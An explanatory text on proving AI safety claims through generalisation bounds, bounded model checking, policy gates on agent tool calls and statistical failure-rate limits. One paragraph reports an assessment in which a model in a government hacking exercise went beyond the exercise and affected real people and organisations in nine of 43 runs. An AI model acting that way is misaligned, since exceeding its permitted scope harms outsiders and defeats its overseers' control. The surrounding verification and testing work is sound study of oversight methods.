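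With 50,000 training examples, 95% confidence and a training error of 2%, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a penalty of 8.4 percentage points and a bound of 10.4%. For a model that compresses to a million bits, the penalty is 263 points and the bound is 265%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The penalty alone exceeds 100 points when the compressed size is more than about three bits per training example, and most neural networks are far larger than that.

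Classical bounds measured complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. For *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The best known upper limits on the networks' VC dimensions ran from 26 million to 187 million, so the classical bounds were vacuous by several orders of magnitude. Leroux and Marcus (2026) explain in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that a uniform bound over every possible setting of such a network is vacuous, and that newer bounds cover only the settings that training visits.

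Dziugaite and Roy used a PAC-Bayes bound instead. The researcher chooses a probability distribution over models before seeing the data, and the penalty depends on how far training moves from it. They reduced the penalty by adding as much random noise to the trained weights as the network could tolerate. The resulting error bounds were 16–22%. When they gave the images random labels, so that there was nothing to learn, the bound was 135%, which correctly guarantees nothing. However, the bounds applied to the noisy networks, whose error on held-out images was about 3%.

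Lotfi and colleagues trained a highly compressible version of GPT-2, an early language model, to get a non-vacuous error bound. They bounded its error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) at 96.41%, while random guessing has an error of 99.99%. The bound for the ordinary GPT-2 was 100%. The compressed model often produced ungrammatical text, so the guarantee covered a model of little practical use.

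Researchers usually call a bound non-vacuous if it beats random guessing, which is a low standard for a safety claim. Whether a bound meets that standard can depend on the amount of data. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives bounds for GPT-2 on a measure of prediction loss where random guessing scores 15.6 bits. The bound was 20.1 bits with 32,000 samples and 14.8 bits with 200,000, so only the larger sample gave a non-vacuous bound.

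### Generalisation bounds in 2025 and 2026

Than and Phan (2025) pointed out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that many earlier bounds applied only to noisy or compressed networks. They proposed a bound for the original network, based on dividing the possible inputs into regions. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) train a second, simpler model whose error is easier to bound, and add to that bound a limit on how often the two models disagree on fresh unlabelled data. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a simple classifier that labels each image like its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. They add limits on how often this classifier errs and how often it disagrees with the network, plus a term for how much the network's answers change when they leave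 out part of the training data.

The table compares bounds for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Random guessing has an error rate of 90%.

| Method | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Based on the size of the network's weights | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Than and Phan, as computed by Bazinet and colleagues | 90.6% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | 17.4% |
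| Göring and colleagues | 13.0% |

The networks' measured test errors were about 5–6%, so the best bounds are now within a factor of about three. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, Göring and colleagues reached a bound of 23.1% against a measured error of 20.9%, but they used a nearest-neighbour classifier on top of a network that others had trained. Much of both teams' improvement came from using data that they held back from training.

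Bounds for language models have improved somewhat. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) proves that the gap between training and test error shrinks as models grow, if the training data grow in proportion. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with four billion parameters to solve problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Their guaranteed minimum accuracy was within 6–11 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Many deployed models are over a hundred times larger, and nobody has shown that the compression this guarantee requires works for them.

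*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) has the closest result to the filter claim. The paper tests five models that classify a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe, each adapted by training a small add-on. A standard add-on took up 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and its error bound was 100% even with about 300,000 examples. The most compact add-on can be as small as 80 bits, and its error bounds on the same data were 16.9–22.6% at 95% confidence. Its error rate was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the standard add-on's, so a company may have to choose between a more accurate filter and one with a proven error bound below 100%.

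Even the lowest of these bounds is about 170 times the limit of 1 in 1,000. It also covers a different quantity, because Lamb and colleagues count false alarms as well as misses. If one answer in ten were unsafe, a filter that missed every unsafe answer and raised no false alarms would have an error rate of 10%, within the 16.9% bound. The bound no longer applies if the company changes the chatbot or its instructions, or if users start to send different requests. Göring and colleagues name over-trust as the main risk of such bounds, since a bound on average error does not certify that a system is robust or that a deployment is safe.

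The main practical advantage of Lamb and colleagues' method is that it can use the same examples for training and certification, which helps when labelled data are scarce. The method gave non-vacuous bounds with as few as 792 examples. A company that can obtain 5,000 fresh requests will normally get a much lower limit by testing the finished filter on them, because the model's size then doesn't raise the limit.

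## Checking a limit on the number of steps

The table for the stop controller proved its three-step bound by listing every state the controller could be in after each step. Real software has too many states for such a table, so engineers use a program instead. In bounded model checking, a logical solver searches exhaustively for violations within k steps. The search covers every run of up to k steps, while a test of 50 stops covers only 50 runs. Armin Biere and colleagues proposed the method in 1999, and most large chip makers adopted it within about three years.

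### Turning runs into a formula

The checker works on a model of the system, meaning an exact description of its states and the steps between them, not an AI model. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, write this description as logical formulas. I(s) is true if the system can start in state s, and T(s, s′) is true if it can go from s to s′ in one step.

To search runs of k steps, the checker "unrolls" the system by joining k copies of T end to end. Let s0 be the state at the start, s1 the state after one step, and so on. To check whether the stop controller has always halted after k steps, a solver looks for states that satisfy

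I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ T(sk−1, sk) ∧ ¬Halted(sk)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula requires a proper start, permitted moves and a last state other than Halted, so any solution is a run that breaks the promise.

Two bits encode the controller's state: 00 for Running, 01 for Finishing-1, 10 for Finishing-2 and 11 for Halted. A run of k = 2 steps contains three states, so encoding it takes six bits, which have 64 possible combinations. Only two of these describe real runs, namely 00, 01, 10 and 00, 01, 11. The second ends in Halted, but the first doesn't, so the solver returns Running, Finishing-1, Finishing-2 as a counterexample to "halts within two steps".

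With k = 3 there are eight bits and 256 combinations. The two real runs are now 00, 01, 10, 11 and 00, 01, 11, 11. Both end in Halted, so the formula has no solution. This proves that the controller always halts within three steps.

The solver can find an answer without trying all 256 combinations. It guesses the value of one bit, derives the other values that follow, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. In a larger problem, a contradiction reached with 30 bits still unset rules out about a billion combinations at once. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it.

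Many promises are about a bad state that the system must never enter at all. If B(s) means that s is bad, the formula becomes

I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ T(sk−1, sk) ∧ (B(s0) ∨ B(s1) ∨ … ∨ B(sk))

where ∨ means "or". Biere and colleagues give the example of two processes that share a resource which only one may use at a time. Each process has a bit that is 1 while it uses the resource, so the bad state is 11. The system starts in 00, and they add a faulty move from 10 to 11. A search with k = 1 finds nothing wrong, but with k = 2 the solver returns the run 00, 10, 11.

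A solution to the formula is always a real violation in the model. If there is no solution, the system may still go wrong after step k, so Kroening, Ouaknine and colleagues call this outcome inconclusive in *Linear Completeness Thresholds for Bounded Model Checking*. The outcome is conclusive for "halts within three steps", because that guarantee covers only the first three steps, but not for guarantees that use "never" or "eventually".

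### How many steps are enough

A completeness threshold is a number of steps such that finding no violation within it proves there is none at any length. Every finite model has one. If a violation means reaching a bad state, a shortest run to a bad state never visits the same state twice, because we could shorten it by cutting out everything between the two visits. A system with n states therefore never needs a search of more than n − 1 steps. That is three steps for the stop controller, but 2^64 − 1 for a machine with 64 bits of memory, which is far too many to search.

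We would like the smallest threshold, but finding it is at least as hard as the original problem. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues explain in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* that the smallest threshold is zero if the system has no violation, and otherwise the length of the shortest violation. Anyone who knew this number could tell whether the system is safe by checking only the starting state.

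Checkers therefore use larger numbers that they can calculate from the map of states and moves. Biere and colleagues define two:

- The reachability diameter is the number of steps within which the system can reach every state that it can reach at all.
- The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest run from a starting state that never visits a state twice.

The stop controller can reach Finishing-1 in one step, and Finishing-2 and Halted in two, so its reachability diameter is 2. Its longest run without repeating a state goes through all four states, so its recurrence diameter is 3. Searching two steps is enough to show that the controller never enters a given bad state.

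The reachability diameter gives the shorter search but is hard to compute. To confirm a value of i, the checker has to show that for every run of i + 1 steps there is a run of at most i steps that ends in the same state. An ordinary solver can't handle a "for every … there is" condition directly. To find the recurrence diameter, the checker only has to test whether there is a run of i steps in which all the states differ, raising i until there is none. A shortest route never repeats a state, so the recurrence diameter is at least as large as the reachability diameter and is safe to use instead.

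The recurrence diameter can also be far too large. Suppose a program has 20 bits of memory and can jump from any state to any other in one step. A run without repeats can still pass through all 1,048,576 states, so the recurrence diameter is 1,048,575. In hardware, Clarke and colleagues attribute most of the extremely long runs without repeats to counters. Circuits without counters are much easier, and they mention a study in which about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20.

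Even with a usable threshold, the search may take too long. The threshold can grow exponentially with the number of bits in a state, and the solver's time can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Clarke and colleagues show that the worst case is therefore doubly exponential, while other methods of model checking are only singly exponential because they record which states they have visited. In the worst case, a solver may consider every route through a program, even if the program has few states. For example, a program that makes 30 two-way choices in a row, with the two branches rejoining each time, has only 91 states but more than a billion routes through them.

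Bounded model checking is popular anyway because most users want to find bugs, and many bugs need only a few steps. Biere and colleagues report that engineers at Compaq used it on a microprocessor's memory system. It took 85 seconds to find a bug 25 steps deep, while an older method took more than 17 hours. For a bug 144 steps deep, it took three hours and the older method took twelve. In 2003 they considered about 80 steps the usual limit. Solvers have become much faster since then, but the search still gets harder as the number of steps grows.

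### Proving that something eventually happens

No log can refute the liveness property "the agent eventually halts", but a bounded search sometimes can, because the checker uses T, which defines the possible next moves. Suppose we drop the assumption that the modified controller, which can return from Finishing-2 to Finishing-1, never repeats this loop forever. With k = 2, the checker finds the run Running, Finishing-1, Finishing-2, and T permits a move from Finishing-2 back to Finishing-1. Repeating the loop forever gives a run that never halts. The checker searches for such runs by adding the condition that sk can move to a state already in the run.

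The claim can also be proved by a bounded search. Biere and colleagues state a theorem that "eventually p" holds on all runs of a finite model exactly when there is some k for which this formula is true of all possible states s0 to sk:

I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ T(sk−1, sk) → p(s0) ∨ p(s1) ∨ … ∨ p(sk)

The arrow means "implies", so the formula requires every run of k steps to reach p at some step. Such a k exists whenever the claim is true, because a run that avoided p for long enough would contain a loop that the system could repeat forever without reaching p.

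For the original stop controller, with p meaning "Halted", the formula fails for k = 0, 1 and 2 and holds for k = 3. The search proves that the controller halts and finds the uniform bound. A checker can alternate between looking for a k that makes the formula hold and looking for a loop that avoids p. One of the searches must succeed, so the checker reaches an answer if it has enough time and memory.

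The theorem doesn't cover the queue controller, which has infinitely many states, or the modified controller with its assumption restored. Both always halt, but no fixed k limits the number of steps either can take.

### Removing the bound by induction

A checker can sometimes prove that a bad state never occurs without searching up to a completeness threshold. Ordinary induction shows that the starting state is good and that a good state can only lead to another good state. A method called k-induction needs two weaker facts:

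- The first k states of every run are good.
- After any k good states in a row, the next state is also good.

The row in the second fact can begin in any state, even one the system never reaches. Together, the two facts cover runs of every length.

Suppose an engineer left test code in the stop controller. It adds a state Test-1 that leads to Test-2, which leads to Broken, where the controller ignores stop commands. Nothing leads into Test-1, so the controller can never reach Broken from Running. Ordinary induction can't prove this, because Test-2 is good and leads to Broken. Checking two good states in a row isn't enough either, because Test-1 and Test-2 are both good and lead to Broken. But three good states in a row never lead to Broken, and the first three states of every run from Running are good, so the proof succeeds with k = 3.

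If the controller could also stay in Test-1 for any number of steps, rows of good states of every length could lead to Broken, and the proof would fail for every k. The remedy is to consider only rows in which all the states differ, a method Biere and colleagues credit to Sheeran and others. This doesn't miss any reachable bad state, because a shortest run to a bad state never repeats a state, but the solver then has to compare every pair of states in the row.

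Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005) note in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* that k may have to be as large as the completeness threshold in the worst case. The method is also limited to claims that reduce to "the system never enters a bad state". An engineer who understands the design can often help by proving a stronger claim. Here, ordinary induction immediately proves that the controller is always in one of its four original states, which rules out Broken.

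### Loops in programs

Checkers such as CBMC and ESBMC (for the programming language C) and Kani (for Rust) read a program's source code, so nobody has to write a separate model. They replace each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. Suppose an agent's software responds to a stop command by running a loop that closes one of the programs the agent launched on each pass. If the checker makes 10 copies and the agent has launched 12 programs, the checker does not examine the last two passes.

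To detect this problem, the checker adds an unwinding assertion after the last copy of the loop body, which tests whether the loop has finished. If no run can fail this test, no run needs more than ten passes, so the result holds for every run that meets any assumptions about the program's inputs. If some run can fail it, the result holds only up to ten passes. The developer can then raise the bound, or change the software so that the agent can't launch an eleventh program.

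Users can turn unwinding assertions off. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) turned them off in *The Illusion of Safety*, where they used ESBMC with ten copies of each loop to check C++ programs. One of the programs repeatedly subtracts a divisor from a number and counts the subtractions. ESBMC returned "success" for it, but in three of eight test runs the count became too large for its variable, which happens after about 2.1 billion passes. Mahmud and colleagues found 99 programs for which ESBMC returned "success" although a test run produced an error.

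A higher bound doesn't necessarily help. When Mahmud and colleagues doubled both the number of copies and the time limit, the share of programs with a definite verdict fell from 21.7% to 16.8%, and violations found from 1,103 to 832. Checking the longer formulas evidently took more than the extra time.

Established projects take more care. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined 2,005 checks in 24 open-source projects that use CBMC or Kani, and all 24 had unwinding assertions on. About half of the checks set an explicit loop bound, and the largest bound in such a check was typically only two. An unwinding assertion would fail if two were too few, which makes the low number less worrying. When Kolyakov and colleagues ran the checks, 1,946 passed and two failed because their loop bounds were too low. Almost all the others ran out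 of time or memory. Each check usually covers one function or a small group of functions, and the checks reached a smaller share of the code in larger projects.

A check can also pass because its specification is wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues found such errors in 35 checks across ten projects. In an encryption library, missing brackets changed the meaning of a comparison, so that a wrong result could pass. In another project, an assumption meant to exclude a few inputs excluded all of them, so the check passed without testing anything. All 21 checks that had one of these two kinds of error, or a third similar kind, passed.

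Checking a claim that ought to fail can catch such mistakes. In *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked six standard benchmark programs. All six passed, and they still passed when the researchers replaced each property with its opposite, because the benchmarks reported an error by stopping the program and the checker treated that as the harmless end of a run. The researchers had to redefine the error before the results were meaningful. A reviewer can ask a developer to show that a check fails when it should, for example that the check on the stop controller fails for "halts within two steps".

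The size of the input often needs a limit as well. A developer who checks a sorting program on lists of up to five items can't rule out a bug that appears only with six. Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, extends completeness thresholds to this problem. Reinhard studies whether programs that go through an array without allocating or freeing memory ever read or write outside the memory they may use. For simple programs of this kind, Reinhard can describe which array sizes are enough to check to prove that this never happens at any size.

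### Checking a function once

If a function has a loop with N passes and a program calls it K times, the checker has to unroll N × K passes. A function contract can avoid this. It states what must be true before a call, what will be true afterwards, and which variables the function may change. The checker first proves that the function meets its contract. At each call, it then checks that the required conditions hold and uses the contract in place of the function's code.

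Wang and colleagues added contracts to ESBMC and tested them on a function that limits every number in a list to a given range and adds up the results. With N = 10 and K = 10, the check took 42.0 seconds directly and 1.8 seconds with contracts. With N = 20 and K = 10, the direct check had not finished after 120 seconds, while the check with contracts took 12.5 seconds. But for a single call with N = 10, contracts tripled the time from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds, because the checker must prove the contract before using it.

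They also tested both tools on part of ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging encryption keys, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. The code processes four lists of numbers, and the standard requires each list to have 256 of these numbers, called coefficients.

| Coefficients per list | ESBMC, direct | CBMC, direct | ESBMC, contracts | CBMC, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 182.0 s | 44.6 s | 6.3 s | 14.4 s |
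| 128 | 495.4 s | 147.7 s | 20.6 s | 58.3 s |
| 256 | Not finished after 600 s | 599.7 s | 104.8 s | 239.9 s |

The paper's abstract reports that neither direct check at full size finished within ten minutes, but CBMC did, with 0.3 seconds to spare. The loops have a fixed length, so the unwinding assertions can pass and the result can be unconditional. That result establishes only that every coefficient ends up in the permitted range, which is much weaker than showing that the encryption works.

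Wang and colleagues proved the logic of their method in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs treat a function as any rule that turns one set of stored whole numbers into another. They don't cover loops, the translation into a formula for the solver, the way C programs use memory, or ESBMC's own code. The most important guarantee is that contracts never hide a violation that a direct check with the same loop bound would find. Wang and colleagues derive this guarantee from the Lean theorems by an ordinary written argument. To support it, they also planted faults in a program, and the contracts caught every fault that the direct check caught.

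In practice, ESBMC's contract check misses some undeclared changes that a function makes, such as adding an item to a linked list, because, unlike CBMC, it doesn't track data stored that way. Also, 68 of the 197 contracts in the ML-KEM code don't specify what is true after the call, so they can't replace the function when a caller depends on its result.

### Checking code that AI systems write

Researchers have used ESBMC to audit large collections of AI-written code. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool, describes FormAI, a dataset of C programs written by various language models, which ESBMC checked within a fixed bound. The defects were the same kinds found in human code, such as writes past the end of an array and arithmetic overflows.

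It is harder to tell whether AI-written code is worse than human-written code. Mahmud and colleagues compared 7,223 programs written by three older open-weight models with 1,695 programs that people had written for the same tasks. Among the programs for which ESBMC reached a verdict, it found violations in 56.9% of the AI-written ones and 60.1% of the human ones. In tests, however, the AI-written programs did worse, with errors in 9.3% of them compared with 2.6% of the human ones.

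The two methods disagree partly because ESBMC checks inputs that the tasks rule out. In one program, it found an overflow that occurs only when the length of a list is about -2.1 billion. It also reached a verdict on only 39.9% of the programs, even after the researchers edited the code to make it easier for ESBMC to read. I would therefore trust the test results more for this comparison, although they cover only the inputs tested.

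A reported violation can come from the checking tool itself. *Decalage* (2026) ran ESBMC on code written by small language models, and in each of three rounds about 80% of the violations were in ESBMC's own simplified versions of the standard C++ libraries. The paper does not count these as defects in the generated code. A developer who reports that a checker "verified" some AI-written software should therefore also report the loop bounds, whether the unwinding assertions passed, and how much of the code received no verdict.

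### Language models and the software around them

Bounded model checking suits a stop controller because the controller has few states, exact rules for moving between them and a precise specification. A language model is a much harder target. Its state includes all the text so far, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Each step is also a huge calculation. CBMC needed ten minutes for a direct check of code that processes 1,024 coefficients, while a large language model performs billions of multiplications to produce one token. (Specialised verifiers for neural networks use other methods, which the section on input changes covers.)

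Another problem is that language models usually pick each token at random, and standard sampling gives every token a nonzero probability. A search for any run that produces a forbidden text would therefore nearly always find one, but the developer would still not know how often such runs occur. There is also no formula for "harmful" to replace B(s).

Researchers have checked language models in very small environments. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool for tasks such as driving a taxi on a grid, where the state is the taxi's position, fuel and passenger. The language model chooses each action from the current state alone. The tool maps the relevant states and the moves that result from these choices, and a program called Storm uses the map to calculate the probability of outcomes such as running out of fuel. Storm does not need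 to analyse the internals of the language model. But if the model's choices also depend on earlier events, every different history becomes a separate state, and the map soon grows too large to check.

Most real agents have memory. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on verifying agents, found no study that applied model checking to realistic long tasks, which can take hundreds of actions. The survey does describe AgentProof, a tool that extracts an agent's workflow from the software that runs it and checks rules about the order of steps. This is possible because a developer has written the workflow down as an ordinary graph.

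Other projects check the rules an agent must follow. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written company policy into a gate that allows or blocks each of the agent's tool calls. The gate decides in microseconds without using a language model, and relies only on real tool results and what the user wrote, not on the agent's claims. *Soteria* (2026) combines formally verified plans with enforcement while the agent runs. Preparing it took a few hours for each set of test tasks, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output. People still have to check that the formal rules match the written ones.

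A checker can also check the software around a language model by allowing the model to do anything. Suppose the model decides, after each clean-up, whether the stop controller should return to Finishing-1 for another unfinished action. The checker treats this decision as a free bit, which can be 0 or 1 each time. When the controller includes the counter that allows at most ten returns, the checker confirms the 23-step bound calculated earlier.

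The bound then holds even if the language model always requests more time, as long as the model can't tamper with the controller. The developer can replace the language model with a newer one without repeating the check.

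## Bounding a failure rate by testing

Exhaustive search can't cover a language model itself, so developers run a sample of tests, count the failures, and use the count to support a stated bound on the failure rate. The arithmetic is the same for a content filter, a chatbot or an agent.

### When no test fails

Suppose every test fails with the same unknown probability p, and no result affects any other. The chance that all n tests pass is then (1 − p)^n. After n clean tests, the developer can rule out every p that would have made a clean result less likely than some small number α. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = α, so the limit is

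p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

at a confidence level of 1 − α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which makes the limit roughly 3/n. A hundred clean tests support a limit of 2.95%, for example, and the shortcut gives 3%.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests without a failure, because that is the smallest n for which 0.999^n is below 0.05. A limit of one in a million takes about three million. Raising the confidence to 99% adds far fewer tests, since a limit of 1 in 1,000 then takes 4,603.

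The 95% is not the probability that a particular filter meets the limit. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 filters, each of which misses 1.1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. About 37 of them will pass all 2,995 tests, and the laboratory will wrongly conclude that they meet the limit.

### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the developer looks for the largest p at which a result this good would still have probability α. This is the exact binomial limit, or Clopper-Pearson limit, and it solves

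Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = α, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. With k = 0 only the first term remains, and the equation is the one for clean tests. For other values of k a computer finds p by trial and error.

| Failures | Approximate limit at 95% confidence | Tests needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2,995 |
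| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,294 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | about 17,000 |

One failure therefore raises the required number of tests by 58%. A developer who planned 2,995 tests and sees one failure can claim a limit of only 1.6 in 1,000. Running another 1,747 tests and claiming the original limit if they produce no failures would give the filter two chances to pass. A filter that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass under this rule 7.6% of the time, so the confidence level is about 92%. The developer has to choose the number of tests in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

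The limit moves closer to the observed rate as failures accumulate, falling from 1.7 times that rate after ten failures to about 1.2 times after 100.

Real tests can be very small. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The exact upper limit is about 34% at 95% confidence, and the lower limit, calculated the same way, is about 11%. Both limits apply to runs of that exercise with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, and are weak evidence about ordinary use.

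### From one query to a deployment

A company usually wants to know the chance of any failure over a whole deployment. By the union bound, the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so if each of N queries fails with probability at most p, the chance of any failure is at most N × p. If p is one in a million, this limit is 0.1% for 1,000 queries but a vacuous 100% for a million.

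If the queries are independent, the exact chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a million queries at a failure rate of one in a million, that chance is 63%. To bring it down to 1%, the company would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million, and checking that rate would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

The 63% figure depends on failures being independent, although the union bound holds either way. Suppose failures come in bursts of 100 because they share a cause, such as a faulty update. The average is still one failure per million queries, but only about 1% of deployments of this size have any failures, and those have about 100 each. A company that can tolerate scattered errors but not many at once needs to know whether its failures cluster, which it can't learn from the average rate.

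Correlation between tests is a more serious problem because it makes the effective sample smaller than the number of tests. Suppose a tester writes 30 dangerous requests and rewords each of them 100 times. If the filter treats all versions of a request alike, the 3,000 tests contain only 30 independent results. Thirty results without a failure support an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, nearly a hundred times the 0.1% that the tester would calculate from 3,000.

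Agents raise the same problem, since each step of a run depends on the steps before it. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) that standard statistical guarantees don't apply directly to records of such runs. A simple remedy is to count each run as one test. If 300 separate runs of 100 steps each finish without a failure, they support a failure limit of 1% per run, but not the limit of 1 in 10,000 steps that we would get by counting the 30,000 steps as separate tests.

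### Combining bounds on several components

Bensalem and colleagues consider a care robot controlled by a language model. One layer of software checks the robot's plan against permissions and policy, another checks that the robot may operate in its current surroundings, and a third controls its movements. A run is safe only if all three layers work.

If each of the three layers fails in at most 1% of runs, the union bound limits the chance of any failure to 3%, so at least 97% of runs are safe. Multiplying the success rates gives 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.03%, but this requires the layers to fail independently and improves the bound by only 0.03 percentage points. An exact calculation multiplies conditional rates: how often the first layer works, how often the second works when the first has, and how often the third works when both others have. Bensalem and colleagues prefer this version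 because each factor matches one stage of the robot's operation.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula meant to tighten the union bound by adding back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. It is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. Suppose one shared fault disables all three in 1% of runs and nothing else fails. The true rate of safe runs is 99%, but the formula adds three times 1% to the union bound of 97% and gives 100%. Adding back the probabilities for only two of the three pairs always gives a valid bound, which here is the correct 99%. The mistake matters in practice because layers built on the same language model may well fail together, as Bensalem and colleagues warn.

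Multiplying failure rates is far riskier for backups, where harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. The filter described earlier misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and the model behind it answers 1 in 10. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000, but the true rate can be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the same wording defeats both safeguards. The smaller of the two failure rates is the only upper limit that always holds.

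The correct product uses the model's failure rate on requests that the filter has missed. To show that this rate is at most one in ten at 95% confidence, the company needs 29 such requests with no harmful answer. If the filter misses one request in 1,000, the company has to run about 29,000 requests through it to collect those 29. Testing the filter and model together for a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 requests with no harmful answer, so measuring the two stages separately saves almost no requests, although the model has to process far fewer of them.

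Confidence levels also need combining. If two bounds each hold with 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 90% confidence that both hold. The company can restore 95% by calculating each bound at 97.5% confidence.

### A certification scheme based on sampling

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a two-stage certificate based on this kind of testing. The first stage is the public decision, described earlier, on a failure rate and domain. In the second, a tester samples the system's behaviour and computes an upper limit on its failure rate. The tester needs the system's output scores but not its code or weights, so an outside body can repeat the test after every update.

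For their example of an automatic brake, Levy and Perl divide the permitted rate among the conditions that could cause a failure. They multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often the car meets that condition, and the sum must not exceed the limit. With invented numbers, a budget of one failure in a billion hours could look like this:

| Condition | Share of driving hours | Permitted failures per billion such hours | Share of the budget |
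|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 30 | 0.3 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rare condition can have a much looser limit than the constant one. But the budget depends on the share of driving hours spent in each condition, so a car sold in a sunnier country may exceed it even with the same software.

The evidence for the second stage comes mainly from small networks. RoMA, the sampling method described earlier, fits a bell curve to the network's scores and calculates the failure probability from the curve. Researchers compared it with an exact count on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, and the results differed by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger networks.

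That is encouraging for a limit of one in ten or one in a hundred. But a failure probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data. If the true standard deviation of the scores is 10% larger than the estimate, the real failure probability is about 25 times higher. A normality test could easily miss a difference in the extreme tail, so I doubt that passing one can justify a claim of one in a billion.

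Levy and Perl's braking example describes the procedure but doesn't report a measured failure rate for any system. They call it a proof of concept and leave certifying a deployed system to future work. They also restrict the certificate to random disturbances, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

Their choice of formula can require far more tests than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, which they use for the final limit, works for any average of scores between 0 and 1, but halving the margin of error quadruples the number of tests required. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence with no failures, it requires about 1.5 million tests. If each test is simply pass or fail, the exact binomial limit requires only 2,995.

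### Failures too rare to test for

Even the exact limit becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one per billion flight hours for aircraft. Demonstrating the first at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 items without a failure, which a robot that handles 1,000 items a day could finish in a month. Demonstrating the second takes about three billion flight hours without a failure. Running day and night, a single test system would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 copies would need about 34 years.

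*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes from such figures that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. It also finds that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the rate at which engineers have found and fixed earlier ones, still require too much testing.

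Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of the same program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and are independent, they fail together once in ten billion hours. But if just one in 1,000 of the first version's failures also affects the second, the joint rate is a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates. To check the assumption, a team would have to look for joint failures, which would take the billions of hours of testing that the second version was meant to avoid.

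Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. Suppose an engineer treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible, then watches a system run for t hours without failing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. For that chance to be 99%, the engineer would first need to see 99,000 hours without failure. Stronger prior evidence would give a better figure, but it would have to come from outside the test.

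*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest".

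AI developers can run a chatbot millions of times without endangering anyone, which aircraft makers can't do with test flights. Three million short queries are affordable, at least if a program can grade the answers, but three million day-long agent tasks would be much harder to afford.

### Forecasting beyond the tests

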